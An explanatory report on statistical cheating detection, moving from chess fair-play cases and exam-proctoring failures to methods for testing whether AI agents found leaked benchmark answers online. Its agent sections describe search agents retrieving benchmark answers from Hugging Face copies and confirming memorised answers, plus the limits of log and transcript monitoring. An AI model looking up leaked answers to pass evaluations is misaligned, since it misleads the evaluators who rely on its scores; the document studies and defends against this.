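Chess.com closed 163,856 accounts for fair play violations in May 2026 (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*, 2026) and 148,623 in June, including those of 18 titled players (*Bears, Bullet, Brilliant*, 2026). If 10–15% of closures still need human review, a team of a little over 30 people must review at least about 15,000 a month. In January, the site closed 0.52% of active users' accounts for cheating (*Fair Play Update*, 2026). This is somewhat below Regan's estimate of online cheating, as expected if the site misses some cheats.

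In the first three months of 2025, Chess.com closed about 314,000 accounts, reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of them, or roughly 56. Chess.com says it deliberately accepts some false positives, because a threshold high enough to avoid nearly all of them would let tens of thousands of cheats continue. The number of successful appeals doesn't show how many such errors occurred, because more than nine in ten players didn't appeal, and an innocent casual player might just open an account elsewhere. Those who do appeal can't examine the secret evidence, and the team that rules on appeals also reviews the original cases. The 314,000 closures also include other violations, such as losing on purpose to lower one's rating.

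### Hans Niemann

In September 2022, the world champion Magnus Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster. Chess.com then banned Niemann and published a report that he had probably used a computer in more than 100 online games, some for prize money (Front Office Sports, *Report Alleges Chess Grandmaster Cheated in Over 100 Games*). Niemann had admitted cheating online when younger but denied ever doing so over the board.

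Regan also examined Niemann's games. He agreed that some of the online games showed cheating but found no statistical evidence of it in the over-the-board games.

The two readings mostly concern different games, so they conflict less than the headlines suggested. For the online games, Chess.com also had evidence that Regan's model doesn't use, such as whether Niemann switched to another window before moving. Past cheating online is a reason to examine a player's other games more closely, but it can't replace evidence from those games. A normal z-score also doesn't prove that a player was honest, since a few engine moves might not raise it noticeably.

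### Hikaru Nakamura's winning streaks

In November 2023, Vladimir Kramnik, another former world champion, made a different kind of statistical argument against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players. Nakamura had scored 45.5 points in 46 online blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. Kramnik publicly suggested that such a streak was too improbable to have been achieved honestly.

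Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, identify this as the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an honest player has such a streak with the chance that a player with such a streak is honest. The second depends on how common cheating is and how likely a cheat would be to produce the same result:

odds of honesty = (honest players ÷ cheats) × (chance of the streak if honest ÷ chance of the streak if cheating).

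Maharaj and colleagues took their starting odds from an assessment by Viswanathan Anand, also a former world champion. They put the probability that Nakamura did not cheat at 99.6%, or odds of about 250 to 1. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) describes this result as robust across plausible base rates. But any such figure will fall if the assumptions are pessimistic enough, as this hypothetical calculation shows. It assumes that a cheater would be certain to produce the streak.

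| Share of players who cheat | Probability of honesty if an honest player has a 30% chance of the streak | Probability of honesty if an honest player has a 1% chance of the streak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% | 91% |
| 1 in 50 | 94% | 33% |

The honest player's chance of a streak depends on the opposition and on how many games one considers. A player who wins 90% of games against much weaker opponents has a 1 in 127 chance of winning the next 46. Over 20,000 such games, the expected number of streaks at least that long is

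20,000 × 0.1 × 0.9^46 ≈ 16.

The 0.1 is there because a new streak can begin only after a game the player didn't win. If the chance of winning each game is 80%, the expected number of streaks falls to 0.14, and the chance of seeing at least one is about one in eight. Almost any strong player who plays often will look suspicious if someone searches a long career for the best streak and then calculates the chance of those 46 games alone.

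Nakamura made a similar point when he accused Kramnik of cherry-picking. Maharaj and colleagues also fault this reply, arguing that it violates the likelihood principle, which holds that the weight of evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each explanation. On that view, games nobody cited don't affect the weight of the 46. But if somebody chose the 46 because they were the best of thousands, that choice is part of the observed data, and a proper calculation has to include it. Nakamura's objection therefore seems sound in substance.

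Chess.com generated nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating, according to *Chess Signatures of Play*. Each time someone runs an ordinary z-test on an honest player, there is another chance of a false alarm. The paper proposes a test that keeps a running total of the evidence and limits the chance of ever flagging an honest player, however many games the monitor examines. In 400 simulated sequences of 46 games by a player with Nakamura's profile, the test raised no false alarms. But 400 sequences can only show that the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.75%, and a rate near that limit would be far too high for screening a large website. The test's limit also applies to each player separately, so a lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000 could still mean 100 false accusations among 100,000 honest players.

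### The harm from public accusations and FIDE's ruling

Kramnik later published statistics about other named players in Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly prize tournament, under labels such as "Cheating Tuesdays". They included the Czech grandmaster David Navara and the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky. The FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission's *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026) records Navara's account of panic attacks, poor sleep and suicidal thoughts in June 2024. Friends of Naroditsky said he was severely distressed and obsessed with proving his innocence. He died in October 2025, aged 29. FIDE's Fair Play Commission mentioned the death in its complaint without implying that the accusations caused it, and Kramnik denied any link.

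The Fair Play Commission asked several experts to examine Kramnik's claims. One of them, David Smerdon, applied Kramnik's own parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks were consistent with normal variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. The experts also objected to Kramnik treating accuracy scores and performance ratings as proof of misconduct.

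Kramnik replied that they had misunderstood the method, which looked for "overperforming streaks" and not simply winning streaks. The ethics panel partly accepted this, holding that the experts could not prove the method unreliable because Kramnik had never fully disclosed it and had refused to answer the investigators' questions. But it also held that even a reliable method would not excuse how Kramnik had used it. The panel noted that the people responsible for the other detection systems do not publish data on named individuals.

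On 3 July 2026, the panel unanimously found Kramnik guilty of bullying and of failing to act as a role model. By a majority, it also found him guilty of offences that included making reckless accusations. Kramnik maintained that he had only published statistics and asked for investigations. The majority focused on what readers would foreseeably conclude from repeated posts linking named players to suspicious results. Khaled Arfa, who chaired the panel, disagreed on this charge. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, citing a 2023 decision on Carlsen's withdrawal from the tournament with Niemann. He also argued that comments by other leading players had given Kramnik reasonable grounds for suspicion.

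The panel banned Kramnik from FIDE competitions and other official roles for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered twelve months of unpaid service to the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. FIDE's management board did not complain until November 2025, although the conduct began in 2023, and the panel thought the distress after Naroditsky's death had probably prompted the complaint.

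Kramnik has sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 and appealed to the CAS, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to the Russian sports news outlet RIA Novosti Sport (2026).

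## Testing an agent's results for signs of outside answers

The chess test relies on a rating to predict how well an honest player should do. Agents have no comparably stable measure because their strength can change suddenly when the developer updates the model or the evaluator changes the prompt, tools or time limit, whereas a chess player's strength usually changes slowly.

Agents' abilities are also uneven, so surprising success is weak evidence that an agent used an outside answer. Suppose an agent passes 20% of a benchmark's hardest tasks, then passes five in a row that all involve date arithmetic. If it had a 20% chance of passing each hard task, its chance of passing all five would be 1 in 3,125. But if it passes every hard task of one kind in five and fails all the others, it has the same average, and its chance of passing all five is 1 in 5.

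An agent normally starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so an evaluator can repeat a task fifty times and remove a suspect source for half of the runs. A chess arbiter can't do this, because a player who replayed a game without a phone would remember the first attempt. The z-score still works, but the expected result can come from the agent's runs without that source instead of from a rating.

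### Comparing leaked tasks with fresh ones

Exam designers have long dealt with people who saw some of the questions in advance, which they call item preknowledge. Such people should do better on the leaked questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. Sinharay (2017), in *Detection of Item Preknowledge Using Likelihood Ratio Test and Score Test*, proposes two ways to test this. Tests of this kind start from a model that links ability to success. In the simplest such model, the chance of a correct answer is

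P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The likelihood-ratio test estimates θ once from all the answers, then separately from the leaked and the fresh questions, and measures how much better the separate estimates fit:

Λ = 2 × (L_leaked + L_fresh − L_all),

where each L is the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers under the best-fitting θ. The score test needs only the single estimate and measures how strongly the leaked answers pull away from it.

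For example, an agent might pass 130 of 200 leaked tasks (65%) and 104 of 200 equally difficult fresh tasks (52%). Λ is then about 7.0. Its square root, 2.6, can be read as a z-score, and an honest agent would show a gap this large in favour of the leaked tasks about once in 240 tests. But if the leaked tasks were easier, so that an honest agent would pass 5 percentage points more of them, z would fall to 1.6, and an honest agent would show the same gap about once in 19 tests.

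The difficulty estimates must come from solvers who couldn't look up the answers. If the evaluator estimates difficulty from other agents' scores and those agents also found the leak, the leaked tasks will look easy and the test will fail to detect the cheating. The comparison also requires many tasks of matched difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-percentage-point gap in pass rates at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need roughly 1,600 tasks in each set if the agent passes about half of them.

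Exam researchers have had some success with this approach. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes a method that reassesses, after every answer, whether a test taker knew questions in advance. On a test where 15 of the 28 questions had leaked, it caught 80% of the people who did and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. If only 0.3% of runs had an outside answer, as on Cybench, a detector with those error rates would be correct for only 7% of the runs it flagged.

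An evaluator may not know which tasks have leaked. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) handles this case by looking for unusual test takers and unusual questions together. Its model attributes every departure from normal answering to advance knowledge of the questions, even when the real cause is that the questions test more than one ability. This is a serious weakness for testing agents, because an agent that is good at web security and poor at cryptography would look as if it had cheated. The paper recommends checking the model on old data with no leaked questions and investigating every flag with other evidence.

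### Agents that remember the answer

A gap between an agent's scores on old and new tasks doesn't prove that it looked up answers, even when the tasks are well matched in difficulty. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a benchmark of 335 web research questions in the style of BrowseComp. Each question depends on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days, such as a minor software flaw or a sports result. Its creators discarded questions that any of three people could solve within 30 minutes or that someone could answer from older pages.

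A separate group of people then tried questions from both benchmarks and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the fresh ones, so the two sets seem about equally hard for people. The 11 agents scored much lower on the fresh questions. The paper's summary gives the drop as 25 to 40 percentage points, but the individual scores show drops of 14 to 36 points, with an average of 29. Simply comparing scores on leaked and fresh tasks would flag nearly all of these agents.

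*LiveBrowseComp* explains its results mainly by the models' memory. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts. On the fresh questions, every model scored below 2% without tools. When agents could search, more than half of their queries started from something in the model's own reasoning rather than from a page it had found. Many agents apparently guessed the answer first and then used the web to confirm it.

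Memory may not explain the whole gap, because copies of BrowseComp answers were also online and some agents may have looked them up. Comparing scores can't distinguish memory from lookup. The ranking of the agents also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 but came sixth on the fresh questions, which is another reason not to use an agent's score on one benchmark to predict its score on the next.

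To screen out remembered answers, an evaluator can run the agent several times without tools and drop every old question it answers correctly. This misses vague memories, because an agent may fail to recall a name unaided but still recognise it on a page. The evaluator can also check the transcript to see whether the correct answer first appeared in the model's reasoning or in a tool result.

A fresh question set also becomes less reliable over time. The LiveBrowseComp questions are on Hugging Face, so an agent tested now may find them there, and a newer model may have learned the underlying facts in training.

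### Shared wrong answers

Correct answers look alike, but mistakes can reveal their source. Exam researchers use answer-copying indices to test whether two people agree more often than chance would explain. A well-known one is omega, which James Wollack introduced in 1997. It first estimates how likely a person of a given ability is to choose each option, including each wrong one:

π_iv = e^(ξ_iv + λ_iv θ) ÷ Σ_h e^(ξ_ih + λ_ih θ).

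Here θ is ability, ξ_iv is the general popularity of option v on question i, and λ_iv shows how that popularity changes with ability. The sum runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to 1. The index then holds the supposed source's answers fixed and takes π_i, the chance that an honest person would have given the same answer to question i. If the two people share M answers,

ω = (M − Σπ_i) ÷ √(Σπ_i(1 − π_i)).

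This is the chess z-score with another person's answers in place of the engine's moves. A match on an answer that the person being tested had a 95% chance of giving adds 0.05 to the numerator, while a match on an unlikely mistake adds almost 1.

Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, tested several answer-copying indices on 12 national school exams in Colombia. To measure false positives, they used 100,000 pairs of pupils who had sat in different rooms and so couldn't have copied from each other. At a threshold meant to flag one honest pair in 1,000, the best version of the omega index flagged between 0.5 and 1.1 per 1,000, while a rival index flagged up to 2.6. To measure how much copying the indices caught, they replaced some of one pupil's answers with the other's. Among the indices that kept close to the intended false-positive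 rate, this version of omega caught the most.

For an agent, the source can be a faulty copy of the answer key. Suppose a revision site posts the answers to a multiple-choice benchmark, and 30 of them are wrong. The evaluator runs the agent many times without internet access and finds that it gives the site's wrong answer 12% of the time on each of those 30 questions, so the expected number of matches is 3.6, with a standard deviation of 1.78. With internet access, the agent gives nine of the site's wrong answers, so ω is (9 − 3.6) ÷ 1.78, or 3.0.

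The probability of a result this high is about 1 in 800 using the bell curve, but about 1 in 140 using the exact binomial calculation. The bell curve is a poor approximation when so few matches are expected. In Colombia, however, where many of pupils' answers matched without cheating, the bell-curve version of omega gave fewer false alarms than the exact version. An evaluator with only a few dozen wrong answers should use the exact calculation.

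The offline runs also control for memory. If the model learned the faulty copy in training, it will make the same mistakes offline. This raises the expected number of matches, so the test will not flag memorized answers as look-ups.

Comparing two agents with each other is more likely to raise a false alarm. Romero and colleagues warn that people with very similar educations tend to give similar answers, and many models have trained on much the same text. Two versions of one model may share dozens of mistakes without any copying. False alarms also increase with the number of comparisons. A class of 30 pupils has 870 possible pairs of copier and source, so a test that flags one honest pair in 1,000 will produce almost one false alarm per class on average.

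When the Colombian exam agency uses the index to mark more than 60% of the pupils in a room as suspect, everyone in the room retakes the exam under stricter supervision. The agency doesn't use the index to accuse individual pupils. Evaluators could also retest agents under stricter supervision fairly easily, since a retake requires only computing time.

### Unusually short or abrupt solutions

Someone who already knows the answer usually responds quickly. The psychometrician Wim van der Linden helped to develop models of how long people take over questions in computer-based exams. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Random Guessing Behaviors* gives a standard version, in which the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve. Its centre is β − τ, where β is the time the question demands and τ is the person's speed, and its standard deviation is 1 ÷ κ. A response that takes time T then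 has the z-score

z = κ × (log T − (β − τ)).

Steps or words generated measure the length of an agent's run better than seconds, which depend on how busy the developer's servers are. Suppose honest runs at the calendar task typically take 40 steps, and the natural logarithm of the step count has a standard deviation of 0.5. About 19 honest runs in 20 would then take between 15 and 107 steps. A run that passes in nine steps has a z-score of (2.20 − 3.69) ÷ 0.5, or −3.0. About one honest run in 700 would be that short.

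A fast run is weak evidence of outside answers unless the agent also succeeds, because an agent that gives up early is also fast. Similarly, *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations* treats an unexpectedly short response time as a sign of preknowledge only when the answer is also correct. It estimates normal behaviour from people who took the exam early and looks for preknowledge among those who took it later, when questions were more likely to have spread. An evaluator can estimate an agent's normal behaviour from runs without access to the suspect source.

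Remembered answers can also make runs short. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* finished many BrowseComp questions after very few searches, but this pattern mostly disappeared on the fresh questions, as one would expect if the agents had been confirming answers they remembered. A shortcut in the tests can also produce a quick pass. Conversely, an agent that struggles for 60 steps before searching for the published repair will have an ordinary run length.

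To catch that agent, the evaluator has to look for an abrupt change within the run. One sign is a long, nearly final piece of code that appears in a single edit after many edits to the wrong function. Another is a sudden switch to the correct answer, like the jump in accuracy Wang and colleagues measured just after agents saw an answer page. The switch may come slightly late, as it did in their medical tests when some websites listed the answer options in a different order and misled the agent for a step or two. The evaluator should therefore check the few steps before the change.

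An abrupt change can also happen when the agent works out the problem itself or reads documentation that explains the bug. The evaluator needs to read what the agent received just before the change, so this test is mainly useful for choosing which part of a long transcript to read.

### A paired rerun with 500 tasks

Paired reruns avoid the need to match tasks by difficulty because the agent attempts the same tasks twice, and only its access to the suspect source changes. Suppose a paired rerun of 500 tasks gives the following results.

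| | Passed without source | Failed without source |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with source | 300 | 25 |
| Failed with source | 10 | 165 |

The agent scores 65% with the source and 62% without it. The 465 tasks with the same result both times say nothing about the direction of any effect, so McNemar's test uses only the other 35. If the source made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a coin. The exact two-sided probability of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 is

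p = 2 × Σ (35 choose i) × 0.5^35, summed from i = 0 to 10,

which is about 0.02. The estimated effect is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7 to 5.3.

The agent may not have needed the source on all 25 tasks. It passed ten other tasks only when the source was missing, presumably by luck, so luck probably explains about ten of the 25 as well. The table doesn't show which ones.

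### Why the evaluator should repeat both conditions

Two runs of the same agent can differ a great deal. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, putting each combination of model, settings and surrounding software through all 500 tasks ten times. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The scores still varied when the models were set to always choose the most probable next word.

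A small early difference between runs can change the outcome. In two attempts to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, the model began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words). One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in only one file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

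The 3-point gap is weaker evidence when an agent's results vary more from run to run. The agent in the example is fairly steady, with 35 disagreements. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies that two identical rounds of 500 tasks would disagree on about 110. If the source had helped on 64 tasks and hurt on 49, the gap would still be 15 tasks, but p would be about 0.19.

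Repeating both conditions averages out much of this luck. For a typical agent, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine rounds of the benchmark in each condition, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Their method gives four for the 3-point gap. These numbers assume an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level. With m repeats, the evaluator calculates the average effect as

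D = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (a_i − b_i) ÷ m,

where N is the number of tasks, and a_i and b_i are the numbers of passes on task i with and without the source. The evaluator can calculate the margin of error from how much this difference varies between tasks.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that a small p-value from two single rounds can't establish a difference. That seems too strong if each task's result is independent, because McNemar's test already allows for luck on individual tasks. In practice, though, tasks share servers, packages and model versions. If a package server fails for an hour during the blocked round, dozens of tasks may fail together, and the evaluator may wrongly attribute the failures to the missing source. Running the two conditions in a random order during the same period spreads such failures across both.

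The evaluator should also do new runs in both conditions instead of reusing the original suspicious runs as the "with" condition. If the evaluator picked those runs because they passed, some of the passes were probably lucky, and the pass rate will drop in new runs without the source even if the source made no difference.

Evaluators may need more than three runs per condition to judge a single task, because an agent's score can vary widely between runs. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office software skills, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. If an agent passes all three runs with access to the outside source and fails all three without it, the difference could still be due to chance. If three of the six runs were going to pass regardless of access, this split would occur 1 time in 20. Ten passes in ten runs with access and three in ten without it would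 be much stronger evidence, since the corresponding probability is about 1 in 650.

### Blocking only the suspect source

A paired rerun measures the effect of whatever the evaluator removes, and blocking the whole internet would remove permitted search along with the leak.

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions), and GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science). They marked a run as contaminated if any URL it retrieved contained "huggingface" and a form of the benchmark's name.

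| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 84 of 2,500 (3.4%) | 52 of 4,326 (1.2%) | 42 of 1,792 (2.3%) |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 86 of 2,497 (3.4%) | 48 of 4,326 (1.1%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.9%) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 80 of 2,379 (3.4%) | 43 of 4,326 (1.0%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.2%) |

The paper's summary says that agents found answers on Hugging Face for about 3% of questions, a figure that fits Humanity's Last Exam better than SimpleQA. The method was crude and could both overcount and undercount. For Humanity's Last Exam, it looked for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete", and it missed every copy on other websites. Users had re-uploaded the questions without the original access restrictions, and some had removed the marker strings.

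A simple comparison of accuracy on contaminated questions and on other questions gave mixed results. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy on the contaminated questions was more than 10% higher for Sonar Pro and 20% higher for Sonar Deep Research. On SimpleQA, two agents got every contaminated question right, a gain of about 7%, but with so few of these questions the gain could be due to chance. On GPQA, accuracy was no better on the contaminated questions and sometimes slightly worse.

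The rerun with Hugging Face blocked, which produced the drop of about 15% mentioned earlier, also showed a drop for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that the simple comparison had missed. Han and colleagues chose the questions based on what the agents had retrieved, not on whether they had passed, so the selection problem described above doesn't explain the drop. A second run with Hugging Face available would still have helped show how much of the drop was due to chance.

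A 15% drop on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by at most about half a percentage point. Sonar Deep Research lost far more, two thirds of its score, when it had no search at all.

In another condition, agents could use only pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with normal search but well above scores without search. Later pages seem to have helped, and some may have been copies of the questions. But a cutoff date also removes legitimate sources published after it, and Perplexity's filter could let through pages with no recorded date.

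These rates are out of date, because the agents are from mid-2025 and Han and colleagues asked for several of the copies to be removed or restricted. The rates also varied by product. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. Blocking one source and rerunning the affected questions is still useful.

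Blocking a page can exaggerate how much an agent needed it if the agent was using it only to confirm what it remembered. In an experiment in *LiveBrowseComp*, six models searched a fixed library of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the correct answer. On average, the models gave the right answer at least once in four attempts for 6.2% of questions, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Searching through irrelevant and misleading pages apparently led the models away from answers they could give without tools.

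Removing one leaked copy from the open web is much less drastic, because legitimate sources remain, but the same thing could happen on a smaller scale. Adding a third condition, in which the agent has no tools, helps detect it. If the agent reliably passes a task with the leaked page and with no tools, but fails when it can search everything except that page, it could already produce the answer on its own, and the page only kept other search results from leading it to a wrong one.

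## What remote proctoring shows about false accusations

Remote proctoring supervises online exams through the student's own computer. It monitors the student's behaviour for signs of outside help, whereas the tests for chess players and exam candidates analyse the moves or answers. Universities adopted remote proctoring hurriedly during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the disputes that followed show how easily honest behaviour can be mistaken for cheating.

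### From identity check to suspicion score

*A Systematic-Narrative Review of Online Proctoring Systems* (Heinrich, 2025) compares the public descriptions of 33 systems. Most follow roughly the same steps. Before the exam, the student shows an identity card to the webcam and films the room, and a locked browser blocks other websites and programs. During the exam, the software records video, sound, the screen, keystrokes and mouse movements. It flags events such as the student switching windows, a second voice speaking or the student's face leaving the picture. Afterwards, a person reviews the flagged moments and decides whether the student broke the rules. Of the 24 systems Heinrich could analyse in detail, 21 raised flags automatically, and three made at least some decisions without a person.

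Proctorio, a widely used system, combines its observations into a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Each kind of event has a weight that the teacher can change, so sound might count three times as much as head and eye movement. The software also counts abnormalities, such as an exam duration that is unusual for the class. By default, it treats a score of 60 or more as high.

All these signals describe what a student does around the time of cheating, not the copied answer itself. For example, Shih, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* that people also look away from the screen while they think, so proctors may agree less often about gaze than about plagiarism, where they can compare two texts. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would be a search that contains the benchmark's name, which is suspicious but doesn't prove copying.

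### The trial at Twente

To measure how many cheats a system misses, researchers need to know who cheated. For *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues hired 30 computer science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands to sit a mock exam. They asked six to cheat by any method they liked, five to act nervously but answer honestly, and 19 to behave as usual. Staff who didn't know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings.

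| | Cheating students identified | Honest students wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Proctorio | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Staff reviewers | 1 of 6 | 1 of 24 |

On its default settings, Proctorio raised no false alarms at Twente because it rated nobody as highly suspicious, including the six students who cheated. No session scored above 51. Another Dutch university recommends reviewing the top 20% of scores, regardless of how high they are. At Twente, that group included only one of the six cheats, about as many as a random fifth of the class would contain. Bergmans and colleagues knew who had cheated and tried to tune the settings to expose each cheat in turn, but still couldn't get three of them into the top 20%.

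The reviewers all found watching whole recordings so boring that they switched to clicking on the moments the software had marked, which meant their judgment was not independent of the software's. They also couldn't see what students did below chest height. Some honest students were flagged because of noise outside or because they looked down to work out an answer on paper.

With so few students, the rates are very uncertain. A system that missed all six cheats could have an actual recall of up to about 46%, and reviewers who wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students could have a false-positive rate as high as 21%. The cheats were also technically skilled volunteers who could plan together, which made them harder to catch than cheats in an ordinary class. A Proctorio spokesperson referred Motherboard to three other studies that covered more subjects and more students, but these used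 surveys or statistical models to estimate how much students cheat, and none was a controlled experiment.

Few other trials exist. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, a 2024 review, reports little peer-reviewed evidence that remote proctoring detects cheating.

### Invented alerts at Duolingo

Proctoring companies often answer worries about false positives by pointing out that a person checks every flag. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) tested this safeguard on the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home. The company's software analyses the rhythm of a person's typing to detect "copy-typing", which means typing out text from another source. The researchers attached fake alerts to 170 sessions that had triggered no real alert and in which proctors had found no misconduct. They mixed these sessions into the proctors' ordinary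 work without telling the proctors.

Proctors rejected only 50% of the alerts that the researchers had made up, and upheld the accusation in the other half. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the experiment didn't affect them.

Duolingo's guidelines may have contributed to the errors. They listed irregular typing as evidence of copying, so a proctor could confirm an alert with the same typing signal that had produced it. New guidelines removed this criterion and required proctors to reject an alert unless the video showed suspicious behaviour. In a second experiment with 170 different sessions, the rejection rate rose to 71%. Proctors also rejected more of the genuine alerts, 13%, up from 9%, and nobody knows how many of those involved real cheating.

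The results also varied with the test taker's nationality.

| Test takers | Fake alerts rejected under old guidelines | Fake alerts rejected under new guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian and French | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |

Each group had only 15 to 30 test takers, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 68% and 18% is unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate analysis, *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) found that proctors were more likely to report violations by people of other nationalities than by people of their own. Decisions that started from an AI signal seemed less prone to this, though the evidence is tentative.

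Duolingo estimates that its software wrongly alerts on about 1% of test takers who aren't copying. If proctors uphold between 29% and 50% of those alerts, they will wrongly find against 0.3% to 0.5% of honest test takers. The true figure could be higher because the fake alerts were on sessions that the software had rated very unlike copying, whereas a real false alarm usually begins with something odd.

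### The Dartmouth medical school case

In early 2021, Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine charged 17 students with looking at course material during remote closed-book exams. Its evidence came from a year of activity logs from Canvas, a website where professors post assignments and students submit them. The New York Times' *Online Cheating Charges Upend Dartmouth Medical School* (2021) reports that Sirey Zhang, a first-year student, learned of the accusation by email during spring break.

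Students replied that they often had dozens of Canvas pages open and rarely logged out. According to the newspaper's analysis, quoted in Techdirt's *Dartmouth's Insane Paranoia Over 'Cheating' Leads To Ridiculous Surveillance Scandal*, such pages can generate log entries when nobody is looking at them. School officials said they had discounted automated activity and that a legal consulting firm had validated their method. But On EdTech reports that, in at least one case, the school later accepted that "automated Canvas processes are likely to have created the data". In another case, a professor told the school that the pages it had cited as evidence contained nothing relevant.

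The school dropped seven cases but punished most of the other students. The Dartmouth, a student newspaper, reported that the school had expelled three students and suspended at least three more, while others failed courses or faced repeating a year. Students said the school had given them incomplete logs. In June 2021, the dean dismissed all the remaining charges and apologised, according to *Dartmouth dismisses online cheating allegations against med students* in Becker's Hospital Review.

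Some of the 17 may have looked something up despite the dismissals, but an automatic request and a deliberate one could leave the same kind of log entry. Searching a whole year of logs made this problem worse, because some automatic requests were bound to coincide with exams. The digital rights group EFF (2021) argued that accused students should see the logs a school relies on, and advised schools that look for technical evidence of cheating to consult technical experts.

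An agent's software makes automatic requests too. In the calendar task, a package installer may fetch an index page listing every release of the library, including the repaired one, while installing something else. A browser loads scripts and images, and to save time it sometimes loads pages the agent hasn't asked for. A search tool may download ten results and pass only two to the model. Each of these requests can look like a deliberate visit in the gateway log.

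The evaluator can identify many of them by running the same software without the model, using a script of ordinary installs and searches, and listing the addresses it contacts. If a run contacts an address that isn't on the list, the evaluator should check whether the page's text appears in the transcript, because an agent can't have used text that never reached the model.

Some researchers still treat log entries as a sign of cheating. In *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, Akçapınar (2026) labelled 23 of 52 programming students in a supervised, in-person exam as high-risk because of events such as copying text, right-clicking and leaving the exam window. A statistical model then predicted these labels from each student's earlier activity on the course website with 73% accuracy, compared with 56% for calling everyone low-risk. Because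 the labels come from the logs, the model predicts which students will leave suspicious entries, and they may not be the students who cheat.

### Uneven flagging by skin tone

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) examined Respondus Monitor, which tracks students' faces and ranks recordings by how much they need review. The researchers collected the software's reports on about 357 students in four science courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020.

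| Skin tone | Students | Average flags per exam | Share of exam with face detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 78% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 87% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 92% |

About four fifths of the gap in total flags came from the software losing track of faces. It flagged students with darker skin as missing from the picture an average of 4.79 times, compared with 0.83 times for students with lighter skin. Women with darker skin received the most flags.

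The researchers also watched the recordings of 298 students and saw signs of possible cheating in 12. These signs were no more common among students with darker skin. The software had given eight of the 12 a low priority, so an instructor who watched only the medium- and high-priority recordings would have missed them. Students with darker or medium skin were somewhat more likely to sit with the light behind or beside them, but the researchers thought this difference was too small to explain the gap. They tested one version of one product and didn't record whether any instructor acted on the flags.

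Respondus says that it systematically tests its algorithms for fairness by skin tone, age and gender, and it has published a white paper on its method. Its fairness page doesn't discuss the Louisville results. The company later reported that its false-positive rate for flags had fallen by 80% in a year, according to Baylor University's *Enhanced Flagging for Respondus Monitor*. The company also switched off face detection for all users at the University of Alabama because of concerns about how the feature worked, according to the university's *Important Respondus Monitor Announcement* to staff.

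A difference between groups doesn't settle an individual complaint. In October 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that VU Amsterdam had not discriminated against a student who had trouble logging in to Proctorio. Erasmus Magazine reports that the university showed the causes included a poor internet connection and the student's glasses. But the institute criticised how the university handled the complaint, according to VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023).

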